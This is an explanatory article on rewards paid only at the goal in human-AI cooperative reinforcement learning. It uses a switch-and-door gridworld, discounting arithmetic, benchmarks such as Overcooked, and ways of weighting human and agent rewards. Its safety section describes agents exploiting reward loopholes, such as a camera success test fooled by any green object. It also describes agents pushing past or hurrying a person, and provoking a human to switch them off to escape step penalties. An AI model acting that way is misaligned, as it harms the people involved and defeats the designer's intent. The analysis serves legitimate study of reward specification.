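# Rewards paid only at the goal when a human and an AI agent work together

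## Tasks in which a human and an agent reach a goal together

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers use this method to train agents, such as robots, game characters and software assistants, to work with a person towards a goal. The simplest reward to specify is a single one given on the step that reaches the goal. The designer must still decide whether the human reaching the goal counts, or only the agent. The reward also doesn't show which earlier steps led to it or which partner took them.

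### The switch and the door

A human and an agent walk on a grid, one square per step. The human is heading for a goal behind a closed door, and the agent is heading for a goal of its own. If the agent walks straight to its goal, it arrives in 4 steps, but the door stays shut and the human has to take a longer route of 9 steps. Stepping on a switch one square off the agent's direct line opens the door for good. The agent can reach the switch on its second step, just as the human reaches the door, so the human can walk through and arrive in 5 steps. This detour adds 2 steps to the agent's route, so it arrives in 6.

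| Agent's route | Agent arrives | Human arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to its goal | step 4 | step 9 |
| Over the switch | step 6 | step 5 |

The agent can save the human four steps by using two steps of its own time. It has no reason to do this if its reward depends only on its own arrival, but it may have one if its reward also depends on the human's arrival. The strength of that reason depends on how the designer combines the two.

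### States, policies and games

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In the example, it consists of the two walkers' positions and whether the door is open. An action is what a player does in one step, such as moving left or waiting. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, which in the example ends when both walkers have arrived.

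The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward of 1 on step k is therefore worth γᵏ⁻¹ at the start. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets 1 for its own arrival gets a discounted return of about 0.73 if it goes straight and about 0.59 if it goes by way of the switch. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a corridor of three cells in which each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The only reward is 1 for entering the last cell. With the same γ, the expected return is 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the first cell. Steps carry no penalty, so discounting alone makes it better to be closer.

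A task with a single decision-maker is a Markov decision process, and a task with two is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions, a reward function for each player, and a discount factor. The players move at the same time. In the example, the agent's foot on the switch opens the human's door, and this effect is part of the rule for next states rather than either reward function.

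In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. The example becomes a common-payoff game if both walkers get 1 when the later of them arrives, which happens on step 9 without the switch and on step 6 with it. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed policy of the partner. If the human walks through the door whenever it is open, the agent's best response in this version is to step on the switch. When the partner's policy is fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so methods for single learners apply. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this stops being true as soon as the partner is learning too.

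A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. The agent taking the switch and the human using the door form one. In a worse equilibrium, the agent always goes straight and the human always takes the long way, whether or not the door is open. Opening the door doesn't help if the human ignores it, and the human can't use the door unless the agent opens it. Neither can bring the joint arrival forward alone, so the pair stays at step 9, even though they share the same interests and would both earn more at step 6.

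### Terminal, sparse, dense and shaped rewards

A terminal reward comes once, when the players reach the goal and the episode ends. In the Pass task of *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019), two agents must cross a 30 × 30 grid through a door, and the team receives a reward of 1,000 only when both stand in the target zone.

The term "sparse" covers more than rewards given only at the goal. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it for rewards that are zero most of the time. The term naturally extends to rewards that equal some other constant on almost every step. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), where a person can step in while a robot learns to handle objects, the robot gets 10 for completing the task and −0.05 on every other step. The constant does not distinguish a good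 step from a bad one, but it does penalize delay, since a hundred wasted steps cancel half the reward for completing the task. Sparse rewards are attractive because the designer has to know only what counts as success. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) makes this point about the simplest version, which gives +1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere.

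A dense reward changes from step to step depending on how well the task is going. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes BRACE, a system for sharing control between a person and a machine. Its dense reward includes terms for helping near the person's predicted target (weight 2.5), making progress toward the goal since the previous step (3.0) and identifying the right goal (2.0), as well as penalties. Removing the progress term hurt performance most, and removing one of the penalties made the system help too much. Dense rewards speed up learning, but the designer has to get many more decisions right.

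Reward shaping means adding rewards during training to speed up learning, while still judging success by the original reward. A shaped reward is often dense, but "dense" describes how often the reward varies, while "shaped" describes the purpose of the addition. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives a clear example, in which a simulated human earns a reward only on reaching its goal cell. To train the simulated human faster, the designers gave it extra reward based on the change in its distance from that cell. They did not include this addition in the robot's reward.

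### The written reward, the received reward and what the person wants

The rewards the learner receives may differ from those the designer specified in the reward function, and what the person wants may differ from both.

Routine engineering, like shaping, can make the reward an agent receives differ from the one that was written. Many programmers rescale rewards to have an average of zero because neural networks learn better from them. Albrecht and colleagues warn that this can change the task, even though nobody has rewritten the goal. In their example, one action brings −1 and ends the episode, and another brings −0.1 and ends it only one time in a hundred. Without discounting, the sensible choice is to stop at once for −1, since repeating the other action brings a total of −10 on average. After rescaling, the second action can bring a positive reward, and the agent may then do better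 by staying in the episode as long as it can.

The gap between the written reward and the person's wishes is harder to close, because the designer may not know what those wishes are. One approach is to include this ignorance in the model, as in an assistance game, where the human and robot share a reward that depends on a goal only the human knows. In the example used in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the two take turns building with blocks, and only the human knows which Tetris shape they are supposed to make. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a similar model in which the two move simultaneously, the human pursues one goal from a finite list, and the robot's policy depends only on the state. In both models, the robot does not know the human's goal, but that goal is assumed to be on the designer's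 list.

The phrase "the human's reward" is easy to misread, because the reward trains only the agent. The human arrives with habits and purposes already formed and never receives the 1 that the program records. In the switch-and-door example, "the human gets 1 on arrival, discounted by γ" is the designer's model of a person who wants to get there soon. If the person is out for a stroll, the open door doesn't help them, and the agent has taken two steps based on a wrong guess.

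During training, a program usually stands in for the person, and that program may or may not have been trained with a reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built their human model without a reward. They recorded people playing a cooking game with each other, about 16 games for each kitchen, and trained a network to copy the recorded moves. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give their simulated user a fixed policy that heads for its goal, and only the assistant learns. The user gets 1 for each goal it reaches, but the assistant learns from a separate reward that measures how much the user's actions can influence what happens next.

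*Assistax* (2025) is a library of simulated care tasks, such as scratching an itch. The robot and a simulated patient share one reward, and the designers can add a separate term to it for the patient's preferences about how the robot does the task. These preferences are invented, so they are useful for testing whether a robot can adapt, but they are not evidence of what patients like.

### The standard test tasks

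Overcooked is the best-known test of cooperation between people and learned agents. In Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns both cooks 20 points, so the game has a common payoff. A cook has six actions: four moves, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Of the five kitchens, Cramped Room makes collisions likely. Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook nearer the onions and the other nearer the serving counter, and in Coordination Ring the cooks have to get past each other on a loop. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them round.

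An episode of Overcooked lasts 400 timesteps, and the cooks deliver as many soups as they can. Rewards are sparse, but they don't come only at the end of the episode. A pair that fails at one soup can still serve the next, and a learner that has discovered how to serve soup gets several rewards per episode to learn from. Success in Overcooked is therefore weaker evidence about tasks like the switch and the door, where each walker arrives only once. In the gridworlds of Yang and colleagues, the user's goal also recurs, moving to another square each time the user reaches it.

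In Level-Based Foraging, players move about a grid and collect items of food. Every player and every item has a level. A group can pick up an item if its members stand next to it, all choose to collect on the same step, and have levels that add up to at least the item's. Albrecht and colleagues give the reward to player i for item f as

rᵢ = (level of f ÷ sum of all items' levels) × (level of i ÷ sum of the collecting players' levels)

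With players of levels 1 and 2 and items of levels 3 and 1, only the two players together can lift the larger item, which gives them rewards of 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. Either can take the smaller item alone for the remaining 1/4. The players must cooperate for the first item but compete for the second, so the general form of the task is not a common-payoff game. In its fully cooperative variant, which *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes, every item's level equals the sum of all the players' levels, so nobody can collect anything alone and each player's reward is a fixed share of the team's. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because task sizes and time limits vary. The 2020 paper stops an episode after 25 timesteps, whereas *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two players, five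 items, a 9 × 9 grid and a limit of 50.

Gridworlds with keys, doors and switches come closest to the example. They derive from the single-player Door-Key task, in which the player finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a target in the next room. *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) uses a version on an 8 × 8 map, with a reward for success that shrinks with time. Multiplayer versions make one player depend on another. In the DualSwitch task of *Option-Critic in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2019), two agents sit in separate rooms, and each can turn on a switch that makes a goal appear in the other's room. Other tasks, such as MultiRoom in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024), require a player to stay on the switch. MultiRoom has five doors that stay open only while someone stands on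 the right switch, and the agents have to let one another through in a set order within 300 steps.

In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) describe Push-Box, a task in which two agents must push a box to a wall. The box moves one square only when both agents push it the same way on the same step. Their only reward is 1,000, which they receive if the box reaches the wall within 300 steps. Agents acting at random will hardly ever get it there in time.

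All the players in these switch and box tasks are programs, but *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) uses Doors, Keys, and Gems with a human in one of the roles. The human wants a particular gem and gives instructions that may be incomplete, and the agent unlocks doors or hands over keys. Outside gridworlds, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) also uses separate destinations. It places a robot and a human at a crosswalk, penalises both for a collision, and counts the goal as reached only when both have arrived.

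*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains the closest published case to the switch and the door. In one run, an agent steps on a red button that unlocks a door, so its partner can finish by reaching one token in the next room instead of two in its own. The helper then keeps out of the way. It had no task of its own in that run, so helping did not delay it, whereas the agent in the switch example gives up two steps.

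## What a reward paid only at the goal asks for

An agent whose only reward is 1 at the goal can raise its expected return by making its arrival more certain or by arriving sooner. The discount factor determines how much certainty is worth giving up for speed.

### Hurry comes from the discount factor

Since a reward of 1 on step T is worth γᵀ⁻¹, multiplying every return by γ changes no comparison between policies and gives a simpler expression:

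return = γᵀ

On this scale, the agent's returns of 0.73 and 0.59 in the switch-and-door example, where γ = 0.9, become 0.656 for step 4 and 0.531 for step 6. Each step of delay reduces the return by 10%, so a delay of seven steps roughly halves it. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 69 steps halves it.

With γ = 1 and no deadline, every policy that is certain to reach the goal has a return of 1, however many steps it takes. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, notes that a learner then cannot tell short paths from long ones. A time limit gives the agent some reason to hurry, because the return becomes the probability of arriving before the limit, but an agent that is certain to arrive in time still gains nothing by arriving earlier.

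Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when γ is just below 1. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful runs take L steps on average. Its expected return is then approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ) × L)

When γ is close enough to 1, L matters only between policies with equal p, so the best policy is the fastest of the most reliable ones. How close γ must be depends on the task. For example, a shortcut might arrive on step 2 but work only nine times in ten, while a safe route always works and arrives on step 3 or 4 with equal probability. With γ = 0.99, the safe route is better, at 0.965 against 0.882. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut is better, at 0.729 against 0.693. Ayoub and colleagues applied discounting to language models solving mathematics problems, counting each token of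 reasoning as a step. This made the reasoning shorter without making the answers less accurate.

### Uncertain arrival times

The main alternative is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call the two forms the goal-reward representation and the action-penalty representation. Both make the shortest path best when the outcome of every action is certain, but the best policy can differ between them when arrival times depend on chance.

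Suppose one route always takes 6 steps, and another takes either 2 or 10 with equal probability. Both take 6 steps on average.

| How the designer scores arrival | Always step 6 | Step 2 or step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.579 |
| −1 per step, no discounting | −6 | −6 |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.9 | −4.69 | −4.21 |
| 1 for arriving by step 7, no discounting | 1 | 0.5 |

With a discounted goal reward, the agent should take the gamble. Arriving four steps early gains it 0.279, while arriving four steps late loses it only 0.183, because each step removes a fixed fraction of a reward that keeps shrinking. The gamble is worth as much as a sure arrival after about 5.2 steps. With γ = 0.99, this rises to 5.9 steps, so the preference for the gamble almost disappears.

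The two routes are equal under an undiscounted step cost, but discounting the step cost brings back the preference for the gamble. The total discounted cost of arriving on step T is (1 − γᵀ) ÷ (1 − γ), which depends on T only through γᵀ. The discounted step cost therefore ranks policies exactly as the discounted goal reward does. Koenig proves the underlying result, that maximising a discounted goal reward is the same as maximising the average of a convex exponential utility of the total step cost, where convexity means a preference for risk.

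This preference for risk matters more when a wrong move can put the goal permanently out of reach. In Koenig's example, one plan reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise loops forever, while the other always reaches it in three steps. With γ = 0.5, the first plan is worth 0.25 and the second 0.125, and the first has the higher value for any γ below about 0.71. An undiscounted step cost rules out the first plan, because an endless run has infinite cost. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, extend the point to robots working near staircases and steep slopes. Only the undiscounted step cost guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal whenever some plan can. Their remedy is to remove, before planning, the states from which the goal is unreachable. Koenig shows that this is enough, because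 when the goal can be reached from every remaining state, the best plan under a discounted goal reward always reaches it.

The effect is often small for ordinary values of the discount factor γ. In a block-stacking task that Koenig analyses, one plan always takes six minutes, and another averages 21 minutes but can finish in three with luck. If γ applies to each minute, the six-minute plan is best for any γ above about 0.4, and the 21-minute plan is best only below about 0.01. The choice of γ matters most when the options have similar average times or when failure is permanent.

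A designer can make an agent more cautious by changing how it evaluates uncertain returns. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) describe a grid with six possible targets and a discount factor of γ = 0.8. An agent that maximises its average return heads for a target four moves away that gives a reward of either 70 or 0. If bad outcomes get enough extra weight, the best target is one eight moves away that always gives 20. The discount factor is the same in both cases, so the added caution comes from the extra weight on bad outcomes.

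Deadlines also need separate treatment. If the person must arrive by step 7 to catch a train, the sure route is twice as good as the gamble, as the last row of the table shows. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, by Koenig, Muise and Sanner, points out that exponential utilities cannot represent realistic deadlines. The planner's state has to include the time already used, since the right choice on step 5 depends on how much time is left.

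### When a step cost makes quitting worthwhile

Many designers combine the two forms, giving a bonus at the goal and a penalty on every other step. In one experiment, a person and an agent moved a ball on a tray together, and the reward was +10 at the goal and −1 on every other step. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal on step 15 receives fourteen penalties and the bonus, for a return of −4. If it can end the episode after one step, its return is −1, so quitting is better. Reaching the goal on step T gives a return of 11 − T, which is better than quitting only if the agent can arrive by step 11.

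The danger depends on whether the agent can end the task without reaching the goal. A robot can avoid further penalties if falling over, leaving the work area or triggering a safety stop ends the episode. When a person is involved, the agent could provoke them into switching it off. With a larger bonus for reaching the goal, the problem arises only in longer tasks, but the designer needs to know roughly how long the task will take. A reward paid only at the goal avoids this problem, because quitting returns 0 and even a very late arrival returns something positive.

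*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method to ensure that penalties stop only when the robot reaches the goal. When the robot runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position, but the goal stays where it was and the penalties keep adding up. With a limit of 100 steps, a penalty of 1 for each step and a penalty of 20 for each reset, a robot that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps gets a total of −385.

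### Training robots to arrive as soon as possible

Vasan and colleagues used this step cost to test the common view that sparse rewards are too uninformative for robots. Their simulated task was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. They compared three rewards:

- a guiding reward, equal to minus the distance from the target, or +1 inside it
- a contact reward of +1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere
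- a minimum-time reward of −1 per step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops.

They trained 30 agents with each reward on an easy and a hard version of the task. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, and slowest and most erratically with the minimum-time reward. Once trained, however, the minimum-time agents reached the easy target about three times as fast as the others and the hard one about twice as fast, and they stayed inside the target longer. On the hard version, they even scored better on the guiding reward than the agents trained on it.

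The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because minimum-time episodes ended at the goal while the others always ran for 1,000 steps. Only the minimum-time agents had to nearly stop, which may explain part of their advantage in staying on target. None of the three setups gave a single reward at the goal either, since the contact reward continues while the agent stays there. The minimum-time result is still relevant to rewards given only at the goal, because with the learning algorithm's discount factor of γ = 0.99, the per-step penalty ranked arrival times in the same order as a discounted goal reward would have.

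The same team then used camera images to train two real robot arms and two small mobile robots, with five runs for each robot. All four learned their task from scratch within hours. The team repeated the comparison with a guiding reward on the two arms. Minimum-time policies again stayed on target longer but were only marginally faster, a much weaker result than in simulation.

The best predictor of success was how often an untrained agent reached the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues adjusted the time limit on each attempt, aiming for the untrained agent to reach the goal at least ten times in 20,000 steps. One arm reached it about 13 times with limits of 75 and 150 steps, but only about 8 times with a limit of 750, probably because it spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions.

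Earlier theory had suggested that a penalty for each step could make up for a lack of chance successes. Koenig and Simmons studied Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated return for each action in each state. If all estimates start at 0 and only reaching the goal is rewarded, they stay at 0 until the learner first reaches the goal. Until then it wanders at random, and the average time to the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a reward of −1 per step, each action the learner has tried looks worse than one it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. If an action in a given state always has the same result, the number of steps to the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Starting the estimates at 1 has the same benefit when only the goal is rewarded. These results assume that the learner can fill in a table of estimates. A robot with a camera rarely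 sees exactly the same image twice, which may be why Vasan and colleagues still needed early chance successes.

Later work supports both points. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) uses MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. When the car received a reward of −1 per step, finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck, and randomly returning the car to the start did not help. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses a policy whose reward depends on where its path ends. Learning slows sharply when the path ends far from the target, but the number of time steps hardly matters. A long task may therefore be easy to learn if early attempts end near the goal.

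Early attempts are less likely to succeed when several agents must succeed together. *CCL* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 only when every agent was at its own goal. A standard multi-agent method succeeded less than 1% of the time on four of the five tasks and 2% on the other. Easier practice tasks raised success to at least 95% on all five, so the agents could learn from the reward once they had a way to reach it. Vasan and colleagues' robots worked alone, so their results are weak evidence about a robot whose success also depends on a person.

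### Is a goal reward the safest specification?

Vasan and colleagues warn that guiding rewards reflect the designer's ideas about how to do the task and can bias the result. Together with the ease of specifying a sparse reward, this suggests a broader argument about safety:

1. Success is easy to define.
2. The agent earns nothing for anything except success.
3. An agent can exploit only what earns it reward.
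4. Therefore the agent can do better only by succeeding, and a goal reward is the safest one to specify.

This argument is partly right, though each premise is overstated. Agents in Overcooked have exploited bonuses for intermediate steps, and an agent with no such bonuses cannot collect them over and over while neglecting the task.

**Success is often hard to define.** In Reacher, the designers had to decide whether the arm only had to touch the target or also had to stop there. Agents trained on the guiding and contact rewards struggled to stop, which would matter if the target were a person's hand. The real robots used camera images to detect success. One mobile robot finished when a green sticky note filled at least 20% of its image, and one arm when a bean bag covered more than 12%. Any green object that filled enough of the image would also pass the sticky-note test, including a person's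 coat. Vasan and colleagues report no such failure, but a robot with more freedom to rearrange its surroundings would have more ways to pass the test without doing the job.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this problem gets worse as agents become more capable. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent achieves them, such as rewarding a coding agent for the number of unit tests its software passes. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, set no higher than the value of deploying a policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises almost any fixed outcome reward will produce such a result unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they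 want, whereas a goal reward is attractive because it requires so little.

The theorem from Marklund and colleagues applies poorly to today's robot arms because it assumes an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and can choose among a vast range of outcomes. They also acknowledge that most known cases of agents exploiting loopholes have been harmless. The theorem covers any reward based on outcomes, including one learned from human feedback, so it isn't a reason to prefer dense rewards. They find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results. A simple goal reward is therefore easier to defend for a weak agent in a confined space than for a strong one with many options.

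**An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal is not penalized for damage it causes on the way.** Suppose the human is standing in the agent's path just before its goal. Waiting one step lowers the agent's return from 0.656 to 0.590, while pushing past keeps it at 0.656 because the reward includes no penalty for knocking someone over. The agent still reaches the intended goal, but by a route the designer would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Adding a penalty for collisions would help, but the designer would then have to list the possible harms, which makes the specification less simple.

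When γ is below 1, the agent also gets a higher return if the goal is reached sooner. If the reward depends on the person's arrival, the agent gains by hurrying them. For example, if a person who would arrive on step 6 takes a two-step rest, the return falls from 0.531 to 0.430, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the rest. The return doesn't include whether the person minds arriving later.

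There is also little reason to think that γ describes how people feel about waiting. Pitis (2019) observes that nobody has established fixed discounting as a model of human preferences. Moghimi and colleagues give a standard counterexample, in which someone prefers $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow but would wait the extra day for $1.10 if both payments were a year away. A fixed γ cannot produce this reversal, because it applies the same discount factor to a one-day delay whenever it occurs. Setting γ to 1 removes the pressure on the person but also removes the agent's reason to finish promptly.

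**The reward is the same whoever does the work.** Suppose either the human or the agent could step on the switch, and both would reach the goal by step 6 either way. The reward for their joint arrival is worth 0.531 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to spare the human the detour. If the human works faster, the best policy may leave most of the work to them, however tired they are. Other people want to do the work themselves, such as a child learning to tie their shoelaces. An agent that ties the laces in two steps gets a return of 0.81, but if it waits ten steps while the child learns to do it, it gets only 0.349.

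## Combining the human's reward with the agent's

The designer combines the two walkers' arrivals into a single quantity, the shared objective, and trains the agent to maximise it. In the switch-and-door example, some ways of combining them lead the agent to open the door and others lead it to walk past the switch, although all of them reward only arrival.

### Five objectives

Let a be the step on which the agent arrives and h the step on which the human arrives. On the scale where an arrival on step T is worth γᵀ, the designer can count:

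- only the agent's arrival, worth γᵃ
- only the human's arrival, worth γʰ
- the sum γᵃ + γʰ, or a weighted sum γᵃ + wγʰ
- the later arrival, so that the reward comes when both have arrived
- the earlier arrival, so that the reward comes as soon as either has arrived.

With γ = 0.9, and a human who walks through the door whenever it is open, the two routes have these values:

| Objective | Direct (a = 4, h = 9) | Switch (a = 6, h = 5) | Better route |
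|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0.656 | 0.531 | Direct |
| Human only | 0.387 | 0.590 | Switch |
| Sum | 1.044 | 1.122 | Switch |
| Both must arrive | 0.387 | 0.531 | Switch |
| First arrival | 0.656 | 0.590 | Direct |

If the first arrival earns the reward, the agent has no reason to press the switch. Opening the door would let the human reach the goal on step 5, but the agent can get there itself on step 4 and end the episode.

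Three of the objectives make the switch the better route, but they reward the agent for different things afterwards. If only the human's arrival counts, the agent gains nothing by continuing to its own goal once the door is open. Assistance games, in which the agent serves a goal that only the human knows, use this objective. If both must arrive, only the slower walker's time matters. The human arrives one step before the agent on the switch route, so the agent loses nothing by crossing in front of the human and delaying them by a step. If the objective is the sum of the two rewards, the agent would lose 0.059 from the same delay.

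The sum also requires the episode to continue until both have arrived. If the program ends the episode when the agent reaches its goal, it never records the human's reward on the direct route, and the route's value falls from 1.044 to 0.656. An agent trained this way could learn to wait outside its goal until the human arrives, even if the door is already open.

If the human's long way round takes 7 steps instead of 9, the detour to the switch still adds two steps to the agent's route but saves the human only two. The sum is then slightly higher for the direct route, at 1.134 against 1.122. The "both" objective is still higher for the switch, at 0.531 against 0.478, because the later arrival is at step 6 instead of step 7.

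The sum is higher for the direct route because discounting makes a step saved early worth more than one saved late. The agent loses 0.125 by arriving at step 6 instead of step 4, while the human gains 0.112 by arriving at step 5 instead of step 7. The same saving adds even less when the human's goal is further away. Moving the human's arrival from step 30 to step 26 saves four steps, as in the original example, but adds only 0.022 to the sum. A discounted sum therefore gives priority to whoever is nearer their goal, which is odd when the human is the one with further to go.

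### The weight at which the agent starts to help

With a weight of w on the human's arrival, the agent should take the switch when

γ⁶ + wγ⁵ > γ⁴ + wγ⁹

which rearranges to

w > (γ⁴ − γ⁶) ÷ (γ⁵ − γ⁹)

The numerator is what the agent loses by taking the detour, and the denominator is what the human gains. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.125 ÷ 0.203, or about 0.61. If the human's long way takes 7 steps, γ⁷ replaces γ⁹ and the threshold simplifies to 1/γ, or 1.11, so an agent that values the human's arrival as much as its own doesn't take the detour. With γ = 0.99, the two thresholds are 0.51 and 1.01, close to the ratios of steps the agent loses to steps the human saves.

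At any one door, raising the weight changes the agent's behaviour only when the weight crosses the threshold. Across many doors, the weight determines how much of its own reward the agent will give up for the human's, and so which detours it will make. The weight also depends on the units in which the two rewards are recorded. If the program records 10 for the agent's arrival and 1 for the human's, the designer has set w to 0.1, perhaps without meaning to.

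Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, express a similar threshold as a share. Suppose two players each keep a share s of their own reward and give the rest to the other. Each player's weight on the other's reward, relative to its own, is then w = (1 − s) ÷ s. Willis and colleagues look for the largest share players can keep such that the choice with the highest total reward is still best for each of them, whatever the others do, and they use that share to measure how hard cooperation is in a given game. For the agent at the first door, w = 0.61 corresponds to keeping 62% of its own reward. At the second door it could keep only 47%, but going straight already gives the higher total there, so under this approach the agent would not need to help.

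Their players are self-interested and agree to exchange real rewards. The designer of a trained agent writes the weight into the agent's reward, and nobody has to agree to it.

### When adding a reward changes the game

Some changes to a player's reward don't affect what the player should do. Doubling the agent's reward has no effect as long as nothing else enters its objective. Adding an amount that depends only on what the partner does also has no effect, because the agent gets that amount whichever action it takes. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considers rules that rewrite each player's payoff separately for each combination of strategies, and proves that only multiplying by a positive constant and adding such an amount will preserve the best responses in every game.

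Adding the human's reward to the agent's is therefore harmless if the agent cannot affect the human's reward. Suppose the door is open from the start, so the human arrives on step 5 whatever the agent does. Both of the agent's routes then gain 0.590, and going straight stays ahead by 0.125. If the door is shut, going straight gains only 0.387 while the other route gains 0.590, so the order can change. With a weight of 0.3 on the human's reward, the agent still goes straight.

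The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the change can be. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

| Choices | Original rewards | Sum, paid to both |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| One defects | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |

With the original rewards, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and receive 1. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, cooperating is better whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that summing the rewards may be the right engineering decision, but argues that designers should report it as a new problem, not as a quicker way to solve the old one.

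With a human partner, the designer can change only the agent's rewards. The agent cooperates because it receives the sum of both rewards, while the human still receives the original rewards and does best by defecting. The human then gets 5 and the agent's side gets 0. The agent keeps cooperating because a total of 5 is better than the total of 2 if it also defected. This does no harm if the agent's 0 is only a number in a program, but if the agent is negotiating for somebody else, that person bears the loss.

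A designer who sets a moderate weight in the hope of moderate helpfulness could instead get an agent that exploits a cooperative human and gives way to a selfish one. The agent cooperates with a cooperator when 3 + 3w exceeds 5, which requires w above 2/3. It cooperates with a defector when 5w exceeds 1 + w, which requires only w above 1/4. An agent with a weight of 0.5, for example, meets only the second condition.

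McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested how people react to agents that take a partner's reward into account. In their game, Coins, a player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but picking up a coin of the partner's colour also takes 2 from the partner's reward. If an agent gives its partner's reward a weight of w, taking the partner's coin is worth 1 − 2w to it, so it gains nothing by doing so once w reaches 0.5. They trained selfish agents, which pursued only their own reward, and prosocial agents, which aimed for an equal balance between the two rewards. The selfish agents never learned to leave the partner's coins alone, and the pair's total reward stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they mostly left the partner's coins alone and raised the total.

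In the first of three studies, 101 people played with prosocial and selfish agents. Each kind had a steady version and a clumsy one, which failed to make its chosen move half the time. People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one, presumably because it took fewer of their coins. In the third study, 301 people each played once with a single agent, then chose whether to play with it again or play alone. Their impressions of the agent's warmth and competence predicted that choice better than the score did. These results come from one small game, but they suggest that people notice whether an agent's objective includes their reward.

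### Fairness between the two arrivals

Adding the human's reward to the agent's does not show how the reward is divided between them. For example, a plan in which the agent arrives on step 1 and the human on step 21 has the same total, 22 steps, as a plan in which both arrive on step 11.

| Objective, γ = 0.9 | Steps 1 and 21 | Steps 11 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.009 | 0.628 |
| Product | 0.098 | 0.098 |
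| Both must arrive | 0.109 | 0.314 |

The lopsided plan scores much higher than the even one under the discounted sum, for the same reason that a discounted goal reward makes an agent gamble on its arrival time. The even plan scores higher under the "both" objective. When outcomes are certain, using that objective is the same as maximising the smaller of the two returns, which is a standard egalitarian rule.

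Proportional fairness is a compromise that ranks plans by the product of the players' returns. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) train each agent on the logarithm of its own expected return plus α times the logarithms of the others'. With α = 1, this gives the same ranking as the product. An extra unit of return raises the product more when it goes to a player who has little, so the rule usually leads to a more even division.

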